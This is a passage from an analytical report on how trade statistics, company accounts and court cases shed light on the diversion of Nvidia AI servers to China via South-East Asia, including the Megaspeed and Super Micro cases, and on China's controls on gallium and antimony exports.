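The newspaper counted nearly $2 billion in more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, less than half of Bloomberg's total. Bloomberg covered a longer period, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because Megaspeed reportedly made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. The difference more likely comes from Indonesian imports and other subsidiaries. Someone who searched only for Speedmatrix would have compared less than half of the imports with Nvidia's inventory and might have found no gap.

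Small errors in the import count and the inventory have a proportionally larger effect on the gap between them. If the import count were 5 per cent too high and the inventory 5 per cent too low, the gap would shrink by more than a fifth, to about 39,000. But it would disappear only if the import count were 58 per cent too high or Nvidia's staff had missed more than a third of the chips.

The breakdown by model is harder to reconcile. More than half of the imports were from the Blackwell generation, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, Megaspeed imported at most about 68,000 older ones. But if only a few thousand of the 86,000 chips in the inventory were Blackwells, about 80,000 were older, which is more than the company had imported. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, since Blackwells cost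 more, or the customs records missed some older chips. Either way, the unexplained chips would be mostly Blackwells, which is also Epoch AI's reading.

The best innocent explanation is that the chips were in storage. Megaspeed placed a rush of orders just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, and a company can receive servers much faster than it can prepare a data centre. At 72 chips per rack, 50,000 chips would fill about 700 racks and need roughly 75 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

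Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But it declined to say whether the number of chips in them matched the number outstanding. Knowing that would settle most of the question. By then, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months, a long time to leave such expensive equipment idle.

American officials had worried about stored chips before. People told The New York Times that when a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. Boxed servers may be waiting for installation, but a smuggler can also show them to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere.

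Later deliveries might account for part of the gap. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after Nvidia said it had cut the company off in 2025 (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At $34,000 each, that is about 23,000 GPUs. Bloomberg's import count would include those that arrived by November 2025, but Nvidia's staff could not have seen any that arrived after their visits. The later imports also show the limits of a seller's blacklist, since a distributor or server maker may already have the hardware when Nvidia cuts off a customer.

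Megaspeed denied wrongdoing and said it followed all applicable laws, including American export controls. Nvidia's replies changed over time. In October 2025 it said it had found "no evidence of diversion" on a visit that week, and described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud. In mid-November it said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again. That could still leave thousands of chips unidentified, since 5 per cent of 136,000 is 6,800.

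### What the company's accounts and owners add

Company accounts offer a rough check on whether a cloud business is real. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to the business filings described in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). If all that revenue came from renting out chips at $2 to $3 an hour each in the second half of 2024, it would represent 22,000 to 34,000 chips in constant use. The $1 billion of hardware that Speedmatrix bought in its first three months would have contained about 30,000 chips. The accounts are therefore consistent with Megaspeed renting out most of its early purchases. They provide little evidence about the Blackwells, because most of those arrived in 2025.

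The source of the money is less clear. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), and the filings show less than $1 million going to investing activities in 2024. A company that pays cash for servers to rent out would normally record the payments under investing activities. Megaspeed may have bought the servers on credit from its suppliers or leased them. It could also have recorded them as goods for resale, in which case the payments would appear elsewhere in the accounts. The notes to the accounts should show which, and a large stock of servers for resale would be a good reason to ask for the invoices.

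The purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent at the time, even if every chip is accounted for. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

That is formally correct. 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company, and four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. But a human resources manager in Singapore told The New York Times that most directors were based in China and most clients were Chinese.

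C4ADS examined the ownership in September 2026 and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Such ties, even if confirmed, would not establish that there is a Chinese parent company. C4ADS attributes the $4.6 billion import figure to press reports, so its study is not an independent count of the chips.

### The investigations by December 2026

American officials were investigating Megaspeed well before the press counted its chips. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated 17 November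 2026, gives no number of missing chips and announces no charges against Megaspeed.

A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and related companies to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule lists seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

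The most direct evidence that hardware reached China came at the end of November. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang and traced one GB300 rack to Gigabyte. TechSpot reported that Gigabyte said it had shipped what appears to be the same machine to Malaysia. If it is the same machine, somebody moved it from Malaysia to China. That is better evidence of diversion than a gap between two totals, but it concerns one rack, and Gigabyte's statement doesn't establish that Megaspeed was the Malaysian buyer.

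A better count of Megaspeed's GPUs may be coming. The company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of them, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The result will be most useful if the firm records serial numbers and lets someone outside Megaspeed compare them with the manufacturers' shipping lists. But Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centres, one of Megaspeed's landlords, has removed it as a tenant, so some machines may have moved for ordinary reasons since Nvidia catalogued them.

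As of early December 2026, no public document establishes how many of the 50,000 chips, if any, reached China.

### Singapore in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's revenue by country can differ greatly from where its products are delivered. In the quarter to October 2024, Singapore was its second-largest market, with about 22 per cent of revenue, or nearly $8 billion. TrendForce reported that, according to the Singaporean government, products physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's sales.

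Both figures can be right because they measure different things. At the time, Nvidia divided its revenue by billing location, the place where it sent the invoice. A multinational company may buy servers through an office in Singapore and have them delivered to Johor, Tokyo or Texas. Nvidia's accounts then show a sale to Singapore, but the servers may never pass through Singaporean customs.

The reverse can happen too. Most of the chips that Speedmatrix imported came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. If Nvidia invoiced Aivres in California, Nvidia's accounts would have recorded an American sale, although the chips ended up with a Singaporean company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

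A rise in Nvidia's Singapore invoices is not evidence of smuggling, although some writers took it as such. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s “High-End” AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia* cited a rise of up to 740 per cent in Nvidia's Singapore sales while arguing that high-end hardware was clearly reaching China through South-East Asia. Some high-end hardware was reaching China that way.

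The low delivery figure also does not prove that little was diverted through Singapore. Nvidia's sales in that quarter were about $35 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $350 million, almost as much as the $390 million involved in the whole case. In that case, servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that their final destination was unknown (Taipei Times, 2025).

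The delivery figure may also be out of date. *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia* (2026), a newsletter post, puts Singapore's imports of Nvidia chips in April 2026 at more than $2 billion and says most went on by land to Johor. Nvidia expected $78 billion of revenue that quarter, or $26 billion a month, so these imports would equal about 8 per cent of a month's revenue. The comparison is rough because import values can include the rest of the server, and the post's separation of Nvidia's chips from other goods is only an estimate. But even if the true figure were a quarter as large, "less than 1 per cent" would no longer be correct.

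Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and it no longer lists Singapore separately. If the old and new series were joined, sales to Singapore would appear to collapse even if servers were still following the same routes.

Headquarters figures are no better a guide to China's use of the chips. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* contrasts a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero with a mid-2025 estimate from the brokerage DA Davidson. The brokerage traced demand through intermediaries and put China's share of Nvidia's final demand at 25 to 40 per cent. The two don't directly contradict each other, because Nvidia can stop selling to customers in China while Chinese companies go on renting its chips elsewhere.

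### Chips that stay abroad and serve China

A data centre in Malaysia can rent its chips to a customer in Shanghai, who sends data and instructions over the internet and gets back a trained model or answers. The only customs record is of the servers arriving in Malaysia, and anyone who counted the servers there would find none missing.

Such remote access is generally legal under American rules if the provider observes restrictions on certain users and uses, although a BIS rule of November 2026 targets it. It can also be as large as the suspected smuggling. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through the provider Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The hardware was worth more than $2.5 billion, one and a half times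 the value of Megaspeed's unexplained chips.

Smaller companies do the same. 3DTested, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta. Megaspeed rented capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

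The engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with their training data on hard drives achieved the same result with more effort. Trade statistics would not normally record a few hard drives in a suitcase, and carrying the data by hand avoids a large internet transfer that somebody might notice. Immigration records could show that the engineers had travelled, but not what they did in the data centre.

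The most useful evidence of remote use is the cloud provider's rental contracts, payment records and logs of who connected to which machines. Outsiders usually have to rely on company disclosures, leaked documents and interviews.

Job advertisements can help, but they are easy to misread. Bloomberg found that a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed had advertised jobs in the Shanghai area involving restricted Nvidia GPUs. The jobs might have been to operate servers in Malaysia remotely or to look after servers in Shanghai.

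Electricity use can show that a data centre's chips are running, but not who is using them. Even a rental contract may not name the real user, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. An investigator would then need to find out who paid the subsidiary and where its engineers logged in from.

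## Prosecutions and seizures: a check on the trade data

Court files and customs seizures provide the closest thing to known cases of diversion. They often give a route, a value and a date, so an analyst can work out how each shipment should have appeared in the trade statistics. But most of the big cases have not gone to trial, and much of what prosecutors describe is still unproven.

The last column of the table shows where the goods would have appeared if everyone had declared them truthfully. It uses the product code that normally applies to servers, not codes from the case files.

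| Case | Goods | Status in December 2026 | Where truthful records would put them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5bn of servers sold to an intermediary; at least $510m allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two defendants not in custody | US exports to Taiwan or South-East Asia, then exports to China, 8471.50 |
| Earthmade | Over $300m of servers, allegedly sent to China | Owner arrested in October | US exports to Malaysia and Singapore, then exports to China, 8471.50 |
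| Singapore | $390m of servers | Four executives charged | US exports to Singapore, then re-exports to Malaysia, 8471.50 |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | 72 servers, RM52.9m | Seized | Exports from an unnamed Asian country, 8471.50 |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, October 2026 | 30 servers, about $12m | Seized | Exports from an unnamed Asian country, 8471.50 |

### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors in New York announced the largest case in March 2026, charging Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers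 in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, from which they went to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they left for China.

In March, prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. Prosecutors seem to have gone further in December. *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes them as alleging the diversion of "over approximately $2.5 billion" of servers. With the chip mix Epoch AI assumes for this case, $510 million of servers is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the total for the full $2.5 billion.

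Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts included conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026). The plea makes the conspiracy much more certain, but it doesn't by itself establish the dollar figures. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

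On 8 December prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, and connected the case to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators acted partly for Megaspeed and its customers. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling. Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, allegedly financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China. Associated Press' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that Shao is believed to be in China, and that Jensen Huang had told lawmakers the week before that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

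Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025 and never had it as a customer. That is compatible with the charges if Company-1 did the buying. In that case, any servers that Company-1 bought for Megaspeed and sent to China would probably be in addition to Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained GPUs, because Bloomberg counted hardware that Megaspeed's own companies had imported.

The American records of these servers may have been accurate in every field used for trade statistics. US export figures use the final destination that the exporter declares, so if the paperwork named Company-1 as the user, the servers would count as exports to its country, even though they went to Taiwan first. The product and value could also be correct. The alleged lie was about who would use the servers, which trade statistics don't record.

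China's figures are harder to predict. If importers honestly declared servers assembled in the United States as American, the servers would be missing from the $3.2 billion gap between China's and Malaysia's records. That gap can be matched with the $2.5 billion in this case only if Company-1 was in Malaysia and the Chinese importers declared the wrong origin, even though the amounts and years are similar. Some importers had a reason to misstate the origin, because in April 2025 China imposed retaliatory duties on American goods that briefly reached 125 per cent.

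A better test would compare China's recorded imports of American servers with American exports of servers to China and Hong Kong in the spring of 2025. If the importers reported honestly, China's figure should be about $510 million higher.

Even a diversion of this size would have been hard to see in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. The "GPU" series rose by about $780 million between March and April 2025, to $2.74 billion. Spread evenly over two months, $510 million is $255 million a month, less than a tenth of April's total. The alleged shipments also took place in the last weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, so smuggling and lawful stockpiling would have produced the same peak and subsequent drop.

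The case also suggests that stock checks can miss diverted servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive Super Micro's auditors, and later used some of them to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, about a fifth of the 10,000 eight-chip servers that $2.5 billion would have bought. Checking serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, because the labels had allegedly been moved. Auditors would have been harder to deceive if they had insisted on seeing the machines run.

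*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that the defendants allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. An electricity bill would have been a better check than a lease, because 10,000 such servers hold 80,000 accelerators and would need about 120 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator.

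### Earthmade, Singapore and the smaller cases

The Earthmade case is newer, and less about it is public. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking where chips are, summarises the charges. Authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about the end users.

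Here too, the American export figures may have correctly recorded the product and the first country. The servers allegedly contained A100s, H100s, and RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, so a search of shipment records only for data-centre chips would miss some of them. The gaming cards also make it hard to convert the dollar figure into computing power. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed but had a list price of $1,599, against roughly $25,000. A million dollars spent on gaming cards can therefore buy several times as much computing power, measured in H100e, as the same amount spent on H100s, although the cards have less memory and are worse suited to large training runs.

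In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a $390 million case over servers sent from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia. They accused the men of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers. According to a headline in The Straits Times, the finance chief of a local technology company has since become the fourth executive charged in the country's Nvidia investigation. If the servers were correctly described, Singapore would have recorded them as imports and then as re-exports to Malaysia. Those records could confirm that the servers moved, but not that anyone lied to Dell or Super Micro about the customer. They also wouldn't show whether the servers later left Malaysia.

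The chips in several smaller American cases took similar routes. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. EconoTimes reports that the shipments were labelled for those two countries, to which exports needed no licence at the time, and that the paperwork looked valid when they left. American statistics would have overstated exports to Malaysia and Singapore and understated exports to China by the same amount.

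A Florida case shows how useful exporters' names could be if outsiders could see them. Prosecutors allege that the buyers used a fake property company in Tampa as a front. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that 400 A100s allegedly reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. A property company exporting data-centre chips should stand out in any list of exporters, but the American filings that name exporters are confidential. A monthly total would show only a few million dollars of computer parts going to Thailand or Malaysia.

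Some cases involve no shipment, so trade data would correctly show nothing. In October 2023 a member of another group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which needed a licence for export to China. The group planned to use buyers in Thailand as cover. A supplier's compliance checks stopped that order and a second one for 500 servers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us".

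This makes it risky to add up the headline values. The Super Micro, Earthmade, Singaporean and Thai cases come to about $3.4 billion, but prosecutors allege that only about $0.8 billion of that reached China, based on the narrower March figure for Super Micro. The rest includes servers whose destination is uncertain and servers that were never delivered. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, gave separate figures in August 2026, when they charged nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips and alleged that 74 of them had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

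### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

A seizure leaves less doubt than an indictment about what was in the boxes, because officers have opened them. In 2026, Malaysian customs seized two consignments in the airport's free trade zone, one declared as "computer components" and the other as electric components. Officials said each had come from an Asian country and lacked the permit needed to go on to another. According to Fortune, they believe one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including these two. A Malaysian company had facilitated each shipment, and customs called it in to help with the investigation.

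The RM52.9 million value of the June consignment includes duties and taxes, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were therefore worth somewhat less than the $180,000 each that the total implies.

The free zone matters as much to the statistics as the false description does. The Next Web notes that goods in such a zone have not formally been imported. Malaysia might therefore have recorded servers in transit as neither imports nor exports, however the sender described them. The false description was more likely meant to mislead the officers deciding which boxes to open than to distort the statistics.

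The country that sent the servers should have a record, but an analyst would need to know which destination and tariff heading to search. Exporters can declare Malaysia or the final country as the destination. "Computer components" would normally fall under heading 8473, while "electric components" could fall under several headings, including the one for ordinary chips.

In any case, neither consignment was large enough to notice in monthly export totals. The October servers were worth about RM50 million, and Malaysia exported RM239.2 billion of goods that month. It would take about 48 consignments of that value to add 1 per cent to the month's exports.

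### What false declarations do to the totals

Declaring a false end user, as alleged in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, does not change the trade statistics. A false product description puts the goods under the wrong trade code, and its effect on mirror statistics also depends on the declared value.

Suppose a sender declares servers worth V as components worth v, and the importer in the next country declares them truthfully. Ignoring freight, the importer's record minus the exporter's record is:

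Gap for servers = V

Gap for components = −v

Gap for all goods = V − v

If the October servers had been declared as $12.2 million of components, the gap would be $12.2 million for servers and the same amount with the opposite sign for components, leaving no gap in total trade between the two countries. If the sender had declared a value of only $1 million, the gap in total trade would be $11.2 million. An analyst who compares only total trade can therefore detect a false value but not a false description. Comparing trade code by code can detect both, but honest disagreements over codes produce the same pattern as false descriptions.

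If both sides repeat the false description, there is no gap for either product, and the totals show a little more trade in components than there was. A false destination raises the exporter's recorded trade with the declared country and lowers it with the real one, but the product total stays correct.

Relabelling the goods themselves doesn't necessarily affect national figures. Prosecutors in Houston allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist, according to EconoTimes. The shipment could still have had the right code and value, but if the paperwork used the invented name, a researcher searching the records for "Nvidia" would not have found it.

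### How the cases came to light

Known cases are not a random sample of smuggling. Most of the American prosecutions concern goods that were in the United States at some point, where prosecutors have the clearest authority and can most easily get documents, but the best-known trade figures concern goods that Taiwan sent directly to Malaysia. If smugglers moved $1 billion by each route, and investigators found 20 per cent of the goods sent through the United States but only 2 per cent of those sent from Taiwan, court files would describe $200 million of diversion by the first route and $20 million by the second. A reader might then conclude that smugglers much preferred the American route. For the same reason, a shortage of prosecutions over Taiwanese exports would not show that the surge in server shipments to Malaysia was legitimate.

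Prosecutors in these cases also use evidence that trade data can't supply. In the Thai case, they relied on a group chat in which the defendants allegedly discussed false documents, and on one reply telling a partner not to mention China. In the Super Micro case, according to Associated Press, they quote a July 2025 message in which Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly. Security cameras allegedly recorded the preparation of the replicas. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). People who plan by phone in a language investigators can read, or who buy from companies with active compliance teams, are more likely to end up in court.

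Trade records seem to have mattered more in proving cases than in starting them. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that investigators in the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. But prosecutors don't usually explain what first made them suspicious, so an unusual export filing could have prompted an investigation without the public knowing. Trade data may also have contributed to the Malaysian seizures. Customs services often use declarations to choose which boxes to inspect, but officials have not explained why they opened these.

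Megaspeed is the best-known case in which public trade records exposed a possible diversion, but the Commerce Department was already investigating the company by then. Shreya, the Indian drug company that exported Dell servers to Russia, is a clearer example of trade records revealing a route that officials had apparently missed. Its sales were legal in India, so the discovery may not lead to a prosecution there.

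Prosecutions also lag far behind the trade. David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed in May 2026, said most such investigations take years. The Super Micro charges came ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and Liaw is not due in court until May 2027. Court cases about the much larger trade of late 2026 may not appear until 2028 or later.

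## Trade data on raw materials, memory and chipmaking machines

The servers in these cases were hard to trace partly because customs codes describe them poorly. Many inputs for making chips are easier to identify. Antimony oxide, for example, has its own six-digit HS code, 2825.80, in every country that uses the system. Customs services record its weight, and a tonne of the usual form contains about 835 kilograms of antimony, whoever makes it. Some inputs also have very few suppliers. China produces 99 per cent of newly extracted gallium, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes most of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon.

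A record with both a quantity and a value lets an analyst separate a change in price from a change in volume:

1 + growth in value = (1 + growth in quantity) × (1 + growth in value per unit)

If the value of a country's antimony imports doubles while their weight stays the same, buyers paid twice as much for the same amount. Comparing value with weight is much less useful for servers, because their prices vary so widely.

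Gallium is harder to follow than antimony. The United States has a separate code for the metal, but at six digits it shares 8112.92 with unwrought germanium, so an international database that stops at six digits combines the two. Gallium is also traded in several forms. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, estimates that the United States imported 25 tonnes of gallium metal and 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. Gallium arsenide is 48 per cent gallium by weight, so the wafers contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, and a search for the metal alone would miss two-thirds of the total.

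Alloys and factory scrap cause a similar problem, because customs records give the weight of the load but not the percentage of each metal in it. Once a material is inside a finished product, the statistics no longer list it separately, so a magnet in a disk drive is counted only as part of the drive.

### Which minerals matter for AI hardware

China controls exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and several rare earths. The logic die of an AI accelerator is mostly silicon with copper wiring and contains at most traces of these elements, though news reports often describe all of them as chip materials. They matter more for the equipment around the die.

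Gallium has the clearest connection to data centres. Gallium nitride is used in their power electronics, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, by Hart and Funaiole for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These parts help convert the electricity supply to the voltages that servers need. Gallium arsenide is used in laser diodes, including some that send data between racks.

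The largest use of germanium in the United States is in optical fibre, which also connects servers (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). Some chipmakers use small amounts of germane, a gas made from germanium. Rare earths matter mainly for their use in magnets, which drive fans, disk drives and the moving parts of chipmaking machines. Yttrium oxide, a rare-earth compound, protects the inside of the chambers where factories etch wafers.

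Antimony has the weakest link to AI chips. Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, attributes 49 per cent of American use to metal products and flame retardants, and 40 per cent to lead alloys and ammunition. A data centre may have antimony in its backup batteries and in the plastics of its circuit boards, but a rise in antimony imports is not evidence that anyone is making more accelerators. Antimony is still worth studying because it is the best-documented case of traders sending a controlled chip material through third countries.

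### China's controls since 2023

In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), published by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, traces the controls that followed. China extended licensing to graphite in December 2023 and antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and in effect barred traders from sending them there through other countries. It added five more metals, including tungsten and indium, to the licensing system in February 2025, and seven rare earths in April. China announced wider rare-earth controls in October, but after Presidents Trump and Xi met on the 30th, the two governments agreed to pause several recent measures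 for a year.

In November 2025, China suspended the ban on sales to the United States. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but three days earlier the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

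Chinese exporters still need licences despite the suspension. Hart and Funaiole found in May 2026 that gallium sales to the United States had not meaningfully resumed. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for customers in the United States. Gallium cost a record $1,850 a kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, while prices inside China had held steady.

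Customs data also revealed a ban that China had not announced. The 2023 licensing rules named no country, but Wachtmeister found that recorded exports of gallium and germanium to the United States stopped as soon as the rules took effect, sixteen months before the official ban. Gallium exports to the Netherlands, previously the main destination for the raw metal, stopped too.

American records showed gallium arriving from China until March 2025, long after China had stopped recording any exports to the United States. This is probably because the United States, like China, lists imports by country of origin, so honestly declared gallium still counted as Chinese after passing through another country. S&P Global quotes a consultant who says China used to be quite tolerant of such re-exports.

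### Antimony through Thailand and Mexico

The December 2024 ban had a larger effect on the routes for antimony. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, about as much as in the previous three years combined. In the same period, both countries became top-three export markets for Chinese antimony, though neither had been in the top ten in 2023.

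Shipping records linked part of the trade to Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals. Thai Unipet sent at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products from Thailand to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was Youngsun & Essen in Texas, which had bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban.

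Those records are public because antimony is cheap enough to ship by sea. Its 2025 price averaged $25 a pound, or about $55 a kilogram, compared with roughly $1,900 a kilogram for an AI server. The 36 bills of lading covered an average of 94 tonnes each, or around four shipping containers.

An analyst can compare tonnages to see whether Chinese exports could account for the trade. *China's Major Antimony Products Trade Sees Dual Decline in Imports and Exports* (2026), by the Chinese commodity-data company SunSirs, lists Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico among the main destinations for Chinese antimony oxide in 2025. It gives tonnages only for Canada and Russia, so subtracting those two from the total gives a maximum for everywhere else.

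| Flow of antimony oxide | Period | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| US imports from Thailand and Mexico | December 2024 to April 2025 | 3,834 |
| China's exports to all countries | 2025 | 5,898 |
| China's exports excluding Canada and Russia | 2025 | 4,575 |
| US imports from all countries | 2025, estimate | about 46,700 |

The last figure is Klochko's estimate of 39,000 tonnes, which counts only the antimony, converted to tonnes of trioxide for comparison with the Chinese figures.

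China also exported about 980 tonnes in December 2024, so at most about 5,600 tonnes of declared Chinese oxide could have gone to Thailand and Mexico over the thirteen months. That would be enough to supply everything the United States bought from those two countries in the five months to April, if most of it went to them and was then shipped on to the United States. The tonnages are consistent with rerouting but don't prove that it happened.

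Thailand may also have processed more antimony ore itself. SunSirs reports that China's imports of antimony ore from Thailand fell by 83.6 per cent in 2025, a drop of about 12,000 tonnes. If that ore was half antimony by weight, it could have yielded about 7,200 tonnes of oxide. Thailand has one antimony smelter and mines little antimony, so much of the ore presumably came from neighbours such as Myanmar. Figures for the smelter's output would help greatly to settle the question.

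Mexico's shipments are harder to explain this way. Mexico also has a single smelter, but United States Antimony reopened it only in April 2025. The company told Argus Media that the plant was receiving material from Chad, Bolivia, Peru, Australia and Mexico. Mexican shipments from later in 2025 may therefore have had no connection to China, but the smelter can't explain much of what arrived in the United States by April.

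The origin rule applies here too, so Chinese oxide that was only repackaged in Thailand should not be in the American figures for Thailand. Either the oxide recorded as Thai was processed in Thailand, or importers declared its origin wrongly. American law doesn't forbid buying Chinese antimony, but from February 2025 the United States put an extra tariff on almost all Chinese goods, which gave importers a reason to claim a Thai origin.

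The events of that summer support the rerouting explanation. In May 2025, China began a campaign against mineral smuggling. By June, its antimony exports to Thailand had fallen 90 per cent from April's record, and it had recorded none to Mexico since April, according to Reuters' *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle* (2025). Ordinary Thai or Mexican factories would not suddenly have stopped needing Chinese antimony just as China began looking for smugglers. However, licensing officials may also have started refusing legitimate buyers.

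The annual totals are more puzzling. Even if all the oxide China declared in 2025 had gone to the United States, it would have covered only about an eighth of American imports. From 2021 to 2024, suppliers outside China sold the United States an average of about 6,300 tonnes a year, measured by antimony content. To supply the rest in 2025, they would have needed to sell about 34,000 tonnes, more than five times as much.

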